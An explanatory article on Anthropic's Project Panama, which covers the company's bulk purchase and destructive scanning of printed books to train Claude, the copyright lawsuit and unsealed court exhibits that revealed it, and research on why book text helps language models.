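# Project Panama: Anthropic's Buying, Scanning and Destruction of Printed Books to Train Claude

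## What Project Panama was and how it became public

Project Panama was Anthropic's internal code name for a programme of buying printed books, cutting off their spines, scanning the pages and discarding the paper. This method is called destructive scanning. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, started the programme in 2024. It bought millions of books, many of them second-hand, and used text from the scans to train the models that Claude runs on.

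The public learned of the project in two stages. In June 2025, a federal judge described the buying, cutting and scanning in a copyright ruling. In January 2026, another judge in the same case ordered the two sides to make public papers they had kept confidential. Those papers revealed the code name, the company's own statement of its aim, and its wish to keep the work quiet. Later coverage often does not separate the two stages and presents facts that had been public since mid-2025 as discoveries of 2026.

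### Anthropic, Claude and the training of a language model

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. The company released Claude to the public in March 2023 and had released seven more versions by June 2025. By then Claude was bringing in over a billion dollars a year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the ruling that first described the scanning.

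Claude is built on a large language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets these values. Software first splits text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and gives each one a number. The model takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares this prediction with what the author wrote and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the author's choice more probable. Given "the judge opened the sealed", a half-trained model might assign most of the probability to "door". After training on enough court reporting, it will assign more to "exhibits" or "envelope". Repeated over trillions of words, these small corrections encode a working knowledge of grammar, facts and style in the parameters.

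Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large body of text to teach the model language in general, and fine-tuning uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set to fit it for particular tasks. *Kwon v. Anthropic* (2026), a complaint filed by R. O. Kwon and other authors, describes these stages and explains why the technical steps matter to copyright lawyers. A developer that obtains a digital book will typically make a cleaned copy, check it against duplicates, combine it with other texts and store the result in several places. Each step makes a copy, and US law generally reserves copying to the copyright owner. The main exception here is fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

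### The lawsuit

On 19 August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bartz wrote *We Were Never Here*, Graeber wrote *The Good Nurse*, and Johnson wrote *The Feather Thief*. They brought a class action, meaning they asked to represent other copyright owners in the same position as well as themselves.

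Their complaint alleged that Anthropic had downloaded their works from pirated datasets and trained Claude on them, according to both sides' lawyers in the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). The files came from shadow libraries, online collections of books copied and shared without permission. Purchased books became part of the case later, as evidence was gathered. Anthropic handed over more than 80,000 documents, and lawyers for both sides questioned witnesses under oath in 20 depositions before the case settled. By the time of the fair use ruling, the authors were proposing two classes, one for owners of pirated books and one for owners of books that Anthropic had purchased, scanned and used in training. The three authors belonged in both. Of the nine titles at issue, the fair use order lists six among the pirated files and all nine among the scanned books.

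### Timeline

- **February 2024.** Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books on a very large scale.
- **Spring 2024.** Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but did not pursue the talks. His team turned to distributors and retailers and asked to buy print copies in bulk.
- **13 April 2024.** A planning memo on Project Panama circulated inside Anthropic, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic“巴拿马计划”曝光！数百万旧书被切脊喂给ASI* (2026).
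- **19 August 2024.** Bartz, Graeber and Johnson sued.
- **23 June 2025.** Judge William Alsup issued the fair use ruling, with its account of the scanning.
- **17 July 2025.** Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two shadow libraries. The class did not cover the scanned books.
- **26 August 2025.** The two sides announced a settlement of $1.5 billion.
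- **End of 2025.** Alsup retired, as AI Law Wiki's *Carreyrou v Anthropic PBC* records, and the case passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín.
- **15 January 2026.** Martínez-Olguín signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), which gave the lawyers until noon on 21 January to refile in public whatever she had refused to seal.
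- **27 January 2026.** The Washington Post published the first report on Project Panama under that name.
- **14 May 2026.** The court heard the request for final approval of the settlement, which it granted in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).
- **15 May 2026.** Kwon and other authors who had opted out of the settlement filed their own suit, which also complains of the scanning.
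- **9 June 2026.** An English-language news site in Panama retold the story in Newsroom Panama's *Anthropic's Secret Operation to Buy, Scan, and Destroy Books* (2026).
- **July 2026.** ISBNdb, a company that sells data about books, put up a page offering to supply AI companies with anything from a thousand to a million volumes, as 新智元 reported.
- **August 2026.** Coverage revived in several countries. It included Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) on 5 August, Gonzales's *Burning the Past to Build the Future* (2026) in the Washington Monthly on 10 August and, on 25 August, an essay by a librarian, Goldin's *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (2026).

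The memo's date is the least well supported in the list. Newsroom Panama dates the documents only to 2024, and the exact day comes from a single second-hand report. That day is plausible because it falls about two months after Turvey arrived. If it is right, Anthropic had a named scanning plan in the same spring that it was asking publishers about licences.

### What the 2025 ruling had already described

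Anthropic's destruction of books was on the public record before 2026. Alsup wrote in the opening paragraph of his order that the firm bought copyrighted books, "tore off the bindings, scanned every page" and stored the results as searchable files. Three pages later, he added that Anthropic had spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often used ones, and that its contractors had stripped the bindings, cut the pages to size and scanned them, "discarding the paper originals". Further on, he referred to copies that were "purchased-and-destructively-scanned".

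Alsup also quoted from Anthropic's internal papers, which used the phrase "all the books in the world" to describe Turvey's task and included a plan to "store everything forever". He called the combined collection of pirated and scanned files a central library. Anthropic disputed this and argued in a later motion that no such library existed. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was replacing a bought print copy with a digital one, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, an entry in the office's public index of fair use decisions, mentions the digital library made from purchased physical copies.

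Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, published on the technology site Futurism, says the lawsuit had unearthed the project the summer before. This is right about the scanning, but the name became public later. *Project Panama*, published on the Moroccan news site Le360, is less precise and says the unsealed exhibits revealed the process of cutting and scanning. The exhibits may well add detail, but the outline had been public since June 2025.

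Outsiders lacked the documents behind the ruling. Alsup quoted them a few words at a time and cited them by exhibit number, and many of the exhibits were on the docket with passages redacted.

### How the court opened the exhibits

Exhibits are the documents that each side attaches to its arguments, such as emails, chat messages, memos and transcripts. A party can ask the court to seal an exhibit, which keeps it from the public, or to accept a redacted version. Martínez-Olguín's order presumes that the public may read court filings and requires anyone who wants secrecy to justify it.

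The burden depends on the filing. If a document is more than tangentially related to the merits, meaning the legal questions the court must decide, a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal it. For anything more remote, "good cause" is enough. Trade secrets can qualify as a compelling reason, and so can business information that would damage a company's competitive position, particularly where the public has little interest in it. "Vague boilerplate language" is not enough, and the court's local rules require the party to state for each passage what interest the redaction protects, what injury publication would cause and why a smaller redaction would not do.

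Early in the case, according to the order, "an epidemic of oversealing plagued both sides", and the judge denied every sealing motion then before the court. The parties persuaded the court to let them try again with narrower redactions. Martínez-Olguín ruled on those second requests in January 2026. The ruling is 21 pages long and consists mostly of a table that lists each document, the passage at issue, the result and the reason. Passages marked "denied" become public.

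The authors also wanted to hide the sums in their publishing contracts and in option agreements with Netflix. Martínez-Olguín let them redact the leading digits but made the rest public, so a reader could see the scale of a deal but not its exact value.

In ruling on Anthropic's requests, she mainly considered whether a passage helped the public follow the argument and whether it was still commercially sensitive. She refused to let Anthropic conceal how many trillions of words it had used in its models: "Is this 10? Is this 10 gazillion? It matters to the analysis." She also unsealed old figures for computing costs, partly because they showed how much money Anthropic had available and had not spent on books. She unsealed parts of a strategy memo from when the data team had four people, noting that it was over two years old in an industry that boasts of its speed.

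Some of the attempted redactions were inconsistent. In one brief, the point that fiction improves a model's prose was left visible, but the matching point that mathematics and science books improve its coding was blacked out. The judge made both public. In the notes of monthly meetings with the finance team, the treatment of books as a capital asset was hidden in some places and visible in others. She sealed only the numbers in those notes. She did the same with a document called "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025", where she described much of the hidden text as "platitudes". She wrote that Anthropic had been given two chances to trim its redactions to that document and that "it blew them both".

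The court granted many of Anthropic's requests to hide material, including file paths, email addresses, most of the detailed figures and a family photograph in a set of company slides. The judge remarked that counsel "recovers some credibility" with the request about the photograph.

She gave the lawyers six days to refile the papers alongside the arguments they belonged to, rather than all together, so that members of the class would have "some shot at ever finding and reading them". Other litigants found them. *Kwon v. Anthropic* cites docket entry 553, filed after the sealing order, for the statement that Anthropic had spent millions of dollars buying and scanning millions of physical books.

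### What the planning memo added

The Post's report appeared six days after the deadline, and Tech Brew (2026) credited it the next day. According to Newsroom Panama, the Post had examined more than 4,000 pages of court documents. 新智元 says instead that a judge ordered over 4,000 pages unsealed, but the order gives no page count, so it is safer to treat the figure as the number of pages the Post read.

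Most of the coverage since has relied on two sentences from an internal planning document: "Project Panama is our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Literary Hub, quoting the Post, attributes both to one document, and Bruggeman (2026), in *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?*, also refers to a single memo. Le360 attributes them to two. According to 新智元, the memo calls Panama a "soft code name" and gives the wish for secrecy as the reason for having one. The documents do not explain why the name Panama was chosen.

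The first sentence reveals less than it seems to, because the 2025 ruling had already included both the phrase "all the books in the world" and the destructive scanning. In the memo, the company combines them as a goal in its own words. Since that is a statement of ambition, the ruling's "millions of print books" remains the better guide to what Anthropic actually did.

The second sentence was new, and readers have mostly taken it as a sign of guilt. Landymore reads it as proof that Anthropic knew how bad the destruction would look, and there is some support for this. Literary Hub, again relying on the Post, reports that the programme worried some people inside the company, and the sealing order lists an exhibit titled "Email re PR Risk". But the sentence as quoted gives no reason for the secrecy, which may also have been commercial. A company that wants millions of used books does better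 if sellers do not know how much it needs and rivals do not start bidding. Anthropic's requests to the court, which focus on prices and volumes, fit that motive at least as well. Both motives probably played a part. The text of the email might settle the question, but the court allowed Anthropic's redactions to that exhibit.

### What stayed hidden

The sealing order left large parts of the project out of view.

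- **How many books.** The court hid the exact numbers that Anthropic acquired and the numbers that went into particular training datasets. In one brief it hid only the first digit of each figure, which gives away the order of magnitude. It also opened the "Quantity" column of a scanning proposal, as a measure of the size of the effort, while keeping the rest of that page sealed.
- **What they cost.** Turvey's declaration gave volumes and prices for books from various sources, and those paragraphs stayed redacted. So did parts of a purchase agreement and an estimate of what Anthropic might invest in books in future.
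- **Token counts by source.** The overall scale became public but most of the breakdown did not. For the first Claude model, the court opened one column of percentages and the labels "Books" and "Academic", and let Anthropic black out the other labels and values in that chart.
- **Papers from disputes over evidence.** The court kept these sealed, subject to reconsideration if the settlement fell apart. It has since won final approval.
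- **"Panama Partnership".** This is the only exhibit in the order with the code name in its title, and the court granted every redaction that Anthropic had most recently proposed for it, without saying how much of the document they cover.

A little of that last exhibit had been public since 2025. The sealing order lists it as exhibit 45 to the authors' reply on class certification, and the fair use order cites an exhibit with the same number from the same filing. Alsup's citations span at least twelve pages, and the parts he described concern how Anthropic's researchers searched the library for a particular book and how the company hoped to improve its catalogue data. This suggests that the exhibit was a working document about using the collection as well as building it. Neither order makes clear who the partner was, or whether the title refers to an outside company at all.

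Alsup found that Anthropic had made its own catalogue of the books it was acquiring, so Goldin goes too far in writing that there is no record of which books were taken. But the sealing order does not list that catalogue among the exhibits, and without it nobody outside the company can check which books were scanned.

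## Why Anthropic wanted printed books

Anthropic wanted books because its staff believed that books improved Claude and that getting the same improvement in other ways would cost more. The company ran internal experiments relevant to this belief, but the court kept most of the numbers sealed. Outside researchers have also usually found that books help, though how much depends on the kind of book and the test. In 2026 some people began to claim that Anthropic wanted old books because no AI had written any part of them. That may be a good reason to own old books, but neither judge gave it as Anthropic's reason when describing the internal documents.

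Anthropic turned to printed books largely for legal reasons. It already had millions of digital books from shadow libraries.

### What a book offers that a web page does not

Training rewards a language model for predicting the text its developer supplies, even when that text is muddled. A developer that wants clear prose from its model therefore has to train it on a lot of clear prose, or pay to correct it afterwards. Published books are a large source of clear prose because an editor has usually cut the repetition and a copy-editor has fixed the grammar. Many web pages are just as good, but they are mixed in with product listings, spam and comment threads, and the software that filters these out makes mistakes.

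Books are also useful because they are long. A model learns to use information from far back in a text only if that information helps it predict what comes next in its training examples. *Technology Tutorial* (Nelson, 2025), the slides the authors' lawyer used to explain language models to Judge Alsup, illustrates this with a 500-page mystery and the unfinished sentence "The murderer is". To complete the sentence, a model needs clues scattered over hundreds of pages. Most web pages are far too short to teach this. Developers commonly join many of them end to end to fill a long training example, but then the first page doesn't help predict the last. In a novel or a work of history, a name or a definition from chapter two may determine what comes next in chapter twelve.

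Books also cover subjects that the web covers thinly, such as the history of a small town or a trade whose handbooks went out of print before anyone put them online. This advantage is hard to measure because most of the questions in standard tests for language models are about things that many people have written about online.

Nelson's slides listed reasons why books are valuable but cited no study to support them, and he had an interest in the answer, since more valuable books would support a larger claim. But the two sides took similar positions. The authors' *First Amended Complaint* tied a model's skill to the amount of "high-quality, longform text" in its training. In its motion for summary judgment, Anthropic (2025) argued that a model needs both long and short documents, and that without this variety it will do fewer tasks and understand less about the world.

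### The reasons Anthropic gave

An Anthropic co-founder hoped that books would teach the company's AI "how to write well", according to court papers quoted by the Washington Post and again in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026). Landymore reported the rest of the co-founder's reasoning, that the model would otherwise imitate "low quality internet speak".

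Alsup described a more commercial motive in his fair use order. Anthropic's customers wanted Claude to write as accurately and compellingly as professional authors, so the company valued books with reliable facts, orderly analysis and gripping stories. Most of all, it wanted "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of", a phrase Alsup took from an exhibit. He found that, over several generations of models, Anthropic had become convinced that books were "the most cost-effective means to achieve a world-class LLM". This finding concerns cost and leaves open whether Anthropic could have achieved the same result without books by spending more.

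The unsealed claims linking fiction to prose, and maths and science books to coding, come from the authors' brief opposing summary judgment. The authors' lawyers had read Anthropic's internal studies, so the claims probably have some basis, but the wording is an opponent's summary. The link between maths and science books and coding makes some sense, because a proof and a program both consist of steps in a formal notation, each of which has to follow from the ones before, and a textbook works through hundreds of examples with the reasoning written out.

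The most telling evidence that Anthropic believed good books improved its models is an internal Slack conversation, which was not written to persuade a court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) quotes from it in recounting that Anthropic's models took a "performance hit" when the company stopped training on pirated books. Staff wanted to "recover" by finding books that at least matched the "old-books quality" of the pirated ones, and this prompted an effort to identify books to buy. The quoted phrases do not give the size of the drop, and other parts of the training may have changed at the same time. Still, Anthropic acted on the belief. In a June 2025 dispute over evidence, it put the cost of its scanned books dataset at tens of millions of dollars, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties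 fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025).

Anthropic's lawyers described books as much less important. In the motion, they called book datasets "only a small part" of the training data compared with web text and computer code, and the three authors' own books a minuscule part. Both descriptions can be true, since a small share of the data can still matter a good deal. Each description also suited the side that gave it, because the authors were claiming that Anthropic should have paid for something valuable, while Anthropic wanted to show that books could never supply enough text for Claude and that even a licence for every book in the world would not have solved its problem.

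### What is public about the internal studies

In an ablation study, researchers train models with and without one ingredient and compare them. Anthropic ran one on books, and the study, titled "Books Data Exploration Scaffolded Results", is an exhibit to the company's brief against class certification. According to the fair use order, staff tested subsets of the pirated books and subsets of the bought and scanned ones to see how each affected a model. In its wider testing, Anthropic tried more, fewer and different books to find a better data mix, the blend of sources on which a model trains.

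Judge Martínez-Olguín's sealing order made only parts of the study public. She refused to seal a page relevant to whether Anthropic had copied wilfully, which Alsup had cited as evidence that the company kept its pirated books after it grew uneasy about training on them. She also unsealed a passage that she described as generalities and most of the text around the graphs. The graphs and several pages of detail stayed sealed, so the public record contains some of the study's conclusions but not its measurements.

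The judge also unsealed an employee's statement that books are better than web content, because the point was "critical to the merits" and she could not see how publishing it would hurt the company. But in an internal write-up on books data that she unsealed too, the author remarked, "I'm not sure there's anything actionable here." The remark may mean that the results were weak, or only that they called for no change of plan, but it is a reason not to assume that every experiment Anthropic ran on books strongly favoured using them.

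"Valuing Tokens" estimates what a given quantity of training text is worth to Anthropic. The judge unsealed the size of the example, one trillion tokens, reasoning that Anthropic could have picked any number. She also unsealed a passage about a "flywheel", business slang for a cycle that feeds itself, and the wording of a sentence about the "soft value" of the tokens. She sealed nearly all the figures, which she called "back-of-the-envelope calculations". A related spreadsheet valued tokens from different sources separately. The judge sealed its financial figures because they would reveal how much each source affected a model's performance, so Anthropic evidently had estimates of that.

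The price Anthropic could justify paying for a book depended on how much it thought the text was worth for training its models. In its motion, Anthropic assumed for the sake of argument that a book holds about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 77,000 words at the company's average of 1.3 tokens per word. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take ten million books. If the company valued a trillion tokens of book text at, say, $200 million (an invented figure), it could pay up to $20 per book, including scanning. Anything it saved on the purchase, for example by buying second-hand, would be a net gain.

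The partly unsealed chart of the first Claude model's training data comes from a declaration by Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. The judge unsealed the column headed "% Unique Tokens" because she wanted the public to see the relative contribution of books, which was an issue in the fair use defence. Two other charts remained sealed.

That column counts each piece of text once, so it may not show how much of the training came from books. Anthropic distinguishes "base" tokens, which are those left after filtering and removing duplicates, from "sampled" tokens, which count a text again each time the model trains on it. Suppose books make up 5 per cent of the unique text, and the model goes through them three times but everything else once. Books then supply 15 parts in every 110, or nearly 14 per cent of what the model trains on. Judge Alsup did make public one passage in the authors'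 brief that gives the share of sampled tokens that came from scanned books. The fullest record would be the spreadsheet of data mixes that Anthropic called its Tokens Formula Log. The company gave the authors a spreadsheet of this kind, then took it back in April 2025. Alsup wrote that where the evidence had such gaps, he would hold them against Anthropic.

### What published experiments found

Researchers outside Anthropic have published ablations. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. In one set of tests, they removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, a public training collection, and measured how well the resulting models answered questions. Nelson's slide quoted their conclusion that the best sources were "high-quality (Books) and heterogeneous (Web)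 data". This finding supports training on books, but it supports training on web text equally, and it suggests that variety helps as well as quality.

On length, Nelson cited *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), by Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton. They continued training an existing model with 8 billion parameters on various mixes of long and short text. The slide applied the word "crucial" to the use of long books. In the abstract, Gao and colleagues call books and code repositories excellent sources of long text, but apply "crucial" to combining them with good short text. So books do help a model handle long documents, but large collections of computer code can partly replace them.

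*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2025) is the most direct test of training on copyrighted books. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues from the National Library of Norway and several universities trained Norwegian models with 7 billion parameters on a base collection, and then on mixes that added copyrighted books and newspapers. The models tended to improve across a broad set of tasks when the team added books and newspapers together. Adding only fiction seemed to make them worse.

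That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that fiction improves prose, and with what Meta found. Meta faced a similar suit from authors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, over the training of its Llama models. In April 2025 Business Insider reported from the filings that Meta's researchers had added pirated books from LibGen to a training mix. Adding science, technology and fiction books, or fiction alone, raised scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, by roughly 4 to 6 per cent, and fiction alone did at least as well as the mixture. Yet Meta argued in the same case that any single book changed performance by less than 0.06 per cent, which it dismissed as noise.

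The two Meta figures are compatible, because hundreds of thousands of books together can change a score even if no single book changes it visibly. This is also why a developer buys books by the million and hardly cares about any particular title. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided the case, treated the general point as undisputed. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* that a model's performance "depends on the amount and quality of data it absorbs".

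The disagreement over fiction probably has more to do with the tests. Questions about short passages have right answers, which training on novels may or may not help a model find. Most standard tests do not measure how well a model writes, which is a matter of judgement but was part of what Anthropic's customers were paying for. The benefit that its co-founder hoped for could therefore be real and hardly show in the published scores, though there is little evidence for it. The outside models in these tests are also almost certainly far smaller than Claude, and training data that helps a small model may matter more or less to a large one.

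There is some indirect evidence that maths and science books are useful for training. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), by Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a small coding model called phi-1, trained on about 7 billion tokens. The team selected 6 billion from the web for being as clear and instructive as a textbook, and an OpenAI model wrote the rest as textbooks and exercises. With only 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, on the first attempt. Textbook-style explanation clearly helped this model learn to program, but the material was mostly about programming, so the experiment does not test whether a calculus book would help in the same way. The team also got this effect without using printed books.

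### Model collapse and books from before 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models have since written a growing share of new web text. A book printed before then almost certainly contains none of this text. Gonzales builds on this point in a Washington Monthly essay, whose summary describes Project Panama as devouring old books for human writing that Anthropic's own technology makes "increasingly hard to find".

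The technical worry behind the argument is model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on the output of earlier models. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency correctly writes 10,000 sentences for its successor to train on. The chance that the phrase never appears is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. If it does not appear, the successor has no example to learn from, and every later model in the chain will lack the phrase too. Common phrases survive and make up more of the text, which becomes less varied over many generations. Each model also passes its errors to the next.

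Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), published in Nature. They further trained a small Meta language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a new dataset. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. The ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept 10 per cent of the original human text in every round, the models declined only slightly.

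Later papers examined that last condition. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, found that models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stopped declining when the output was added to that data. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, showed mathematically, for a simplified type of model, that if even 1 per cent of the training text is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model.

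Real developers are much closer to the case where old data stays. They keep the human-written web each time they train a model, and they filter what they add. The phi-1 result also shows that machine-written text can improve a model when it is made carefully for a purpose. Claude is therefore unlikely to collapse suddenly. It is more plausible that new human writing will slowly become harder to identify, which would make an archive known to be free of machine-written text more valuable.

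The argument, however, poorly explains why Anthropic started Project Panama. Neither Alsup's statement of the company's motives nor Martínez-Olguín's descriptions of the internal papers mentions AI-written text as a reason for buying books. Anthropic already had millions of books with almost no AI text in them, because its pirated collections dated from 2021 and July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It looked for replacements because it had stopped training on those books. The company also didn't limit itself to old books. Its stated aim was all the books in the world, and the scanned titles in the lawsuit include Andrea Bartz's *The Spare Room*, which came out in 2023. Text from before ChatGPT was also available online. Anthropic told the court that it used Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages going back some 18 years, most of which predates ChatGPT.

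Nelson, arguing against Anthropic, raised the idea in the lawsuit to show that AI companies depend on human authors. One of his slides is titled "GIGO – AI Without Human Data", after the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", and two others give the web address of the Nature paper. Anthropic may well have come to value its scans for this reason since 2024, as other buyers might, but that would be a benefit it discovered later.

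### Could Anthropic have done without them?

Judge Alsup wrote in the fair use order that Anthropic could have trained its models without books like the authors', "or any books at all", but would have had to spend more, for instance on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and electricity for extra rounds of training. He relied on Ben Zhao, the authors' expert witness. Because Alsup was ruling on summary judgment, where a judge reads disputed facts in favour of the side opposing the motion, he accepted the point for the authors without putting it to a jury.

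Anthropic argued in its motion that without data on the scale it used, "Claude literally could not exist," and also that books were only a small part of that data. These claims are compatible because the first is about all the training text together. If books were only a small part, leaving them out would hardly have changed the scale. Anthropic would have lost quality and variety, which a company can try to buy in other ways. The existence of an alternative did not decide the case against Anthropic. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, the company needed no particular book, but its use of a large amount of high-quality text was reasonably necessary.

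Books out of copyright are the most obvious substitute, and many are now available in usable form. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues released 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library's collections as *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), containing about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. According to Nelson's slides, the training data of the latest models in January 2025 came to about 9.75 trillion words, or nearly 13 trillion tokens at Anthropic's rate for converting words to tokens. The Harvard release would be about 2 per cent of that. Most of its books are also old. They contain plenty of long argument and edited prose, but a nineteenth-century chemistry text is a poor guide to chemistry, and a model that learned its style mainly from such books would sound dated.

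To train models without unlicensed text, Kandpal and colleagues assembled 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain material for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). Their two 7-billion-parameter models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which used unlicensed text and similar computing power. This is good evidence that a capable model can be trained without copyrighted books. But those Llama models date from 2023, and Anthropic was trying to build one of the best models in the world, against rivals that also trained on books.

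So the practical question for Anthropic was whether buying the missing books would cost less than the extra computing, writing and engineering needed to make up for them. Zhao's declaration contains a figure for part of this, comparing the benefit of books with the computing power needed to get the same result, but Martínez-Olguín kept the figure sealed.

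## How Anthropic moved from pirated files to bought books

Anthropic downloaded its first seven million books, all pirated, from three shadow libraries between early 2021 and July 2022. It began buying print copies in 2024, after staff had grown wary of training on pirated books. It also approached publishers about licences that year, but Judge Alsup and the company's lawyers gave different accounts of how hard it tried.

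### The three downloads

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021, when the company was at most a few weeks old. The collection held the text of 196,640 books, usually with filenames that identified them. Alsup found in his fair use order that Mann knew the copies were unauthorised.

In June 2021 Mann took at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen). The authorities were shutting down pirate libraries run from a central site, so he used BitTorrent, which fetches pieces of a file from many other users' computers. The download took 11 days, according to Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post's report. The files were complete e-books, generally with their covers, whereas Books3 had contained only extracted text.

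The last download came from the Pirate Library Mirror, a copy of Z-Library, which had grown out of a copy of LibGen. Anthropic's engineers therefore compared the mirror's seven million files with the five million they already had, and in July 2022 the company downloaded only the ones it lacked, at least two million. When the mirror became available, Mann wrote "just in time!" and a colleague answered "zlibrary my beloved", according to Alsup's class certification order.

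The seven million copies included duplicates. The engineers seem to have screened out files they already held, which would still let through a second edition or a different scan of the same book. Anthropic ended up with four copies of Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, for example, two of them from the Pirate Library Mirror. Its expert witness searched for 82 popular titles and found 65, 70 and 78 of them in the three collections. Nobody in the case counted the overlap systematically, but Anthropic based its estimate of possible damages on five million different books.

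### Why the company changed course

Anthropic could have bought books from the start. Alsup wrote that it had "many places from which" to purchase them but preferred to "steal" them to avoid what chief executive Dario Amodei called "legal/practice/business slog". Amodei's phrase comes from an exhibit that Judge Martínez-Olguín's sealing order lists as "Email of Comments", in which Anthropic blacked out a data source and a target number of books to acquire. Alsup did not date the email, and he used the phrase again to describe what the company hoped to avoid in 2024, when it was looking for books to buy. Amodei may therefore have been complaining about the work of acquiring books in general, rather than explaining the piracy of 2021. The phrase fits that work in either case, because a company that wants millions of books legally has to find rights holders or sellers, then negotiate, sign and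 pay repeatedly.

Anthropic became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to another exhibit that Alsup quoted. He did not say when this happened or what prompted it. Authors had begun suing AI developers in 2023, which would have given any company holding pirated books a reason to worry. Anthropic stopped training on the files but kept them, and its piracy later cost it about $3,000 a work in the settlement.

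The pirated collection helped the company plan its purchases. Amodei and the head of training discussed the "cost to buy all the books" in LibGen and how likely any given title was to be for sale. Anthropic's buyers then built a database of books that the company wanted but did not yet own. They aimed to buy each book only once, both to avoid wasting money and because the company had already learned that training on several copies of a text made a model memorise it and perform less well.

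Tom Turvey, whom Anthropic hired from Google's book-scanning project in February 2024, was seeking far more books than LibGen held. Hershberger reported that Anthropic put "all the books in the world" at about 130 million. Even if every pirated file had been a different book, the company would have had only about 5 per cent of that total. Staff meant to buy very widely because, according to a company document quoted by the publishing reporter Jane Friedman, having every book was worth more to Anthropic than having a smaller number of acclaimed ones. The main exception was self-published books, which the company considered "lower quality" and did not make a priority.

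### The licences it did not buy

According to Alsup, Turvey first sent "an email or two" to major publishers in spring 2024 to ask about licensing books for AI training, but he let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought that if Turvey had continued, he might have reached agreements, as another large technology company soon did with a major publisher.

Anthropic described a much more serious effort in its motion for summary judgment. It told the court that it had "broadly explored" licensing through publishers and found it unworkable. Several publishers did not hold the necessary rights, and the few that could license their books offered small quantities on terms Anthropic could not justify. Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Penguin Random House, which publish the three authors who sued, offered no licences.

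These accounts overlap more than they seem to. If some publishers offered terms, the contact must have gone beyond an email or two, and Turvey's sworn declaration has about two dozen paragraphs on the subject. But a publisher that had made no offer when Anthropic stopped writing had not necessarily refused. Alsup also had to read disputed facts in the authors' favour at this stage, so his version is the least favourable to Anthropic.

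In November 2024 HarperCollins confirmed that it had agreed to license some of its older non-fiction titles for AI training, a deal that gives an idea of what a licence involved. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. The reported price was $5,000 a title for three years, shared equally between author and publisher, and each author could decline. Alsup did not name the parties to the agreement he described, but this one fits his description.

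At that price, a million titles would have cost $5 billion for three years. The authors' *First Amended Complaint* put Anthropic's total fundraising at $7.6 billion and its expected 2024 revenue at a little over $850 million. Anthropic could not have afforded to license every book it wanted on those terms, but it could have afforded some of them. Ten thousand well-chosen titles would have cost $50 million, and a buyer licensing a publisher's whole list might have got a lower price per title.

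Anthropic's lawyers argued that even at the "wildly optimistic" rate of 1,000 licences a day, signing a million would take more than 2.7 years. The arithmetic is right, but they counted each book as a separate contract, and a single agreement with a large publisher can cover thousands. The company's point about rights was stronger, because many publishing contracts are older than language models and do not mention them. A publisher may therefore have to ask each author before it can license anything, as HarperCollins did, and Amodei wanted to avoid that kind of slow work.

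### Who sold the books

Buying print copies removed most of this work, because a bookseller needs nobody's permission to sell a book. E-books would have been easier to turn into training text, but they were less useful to Anthropic because retailers usually license them on terms that often restrict copying (Publishers Weekly, 2026), while printed books come with no such terms.

Turvey's team emailed major distributors and retailers asking to buy books in bulk for what it called a "research library". The U.S. Copyright Office describes the books Anthropic bought as mostly used copies, while Alsup wrote only that they were "often" used.

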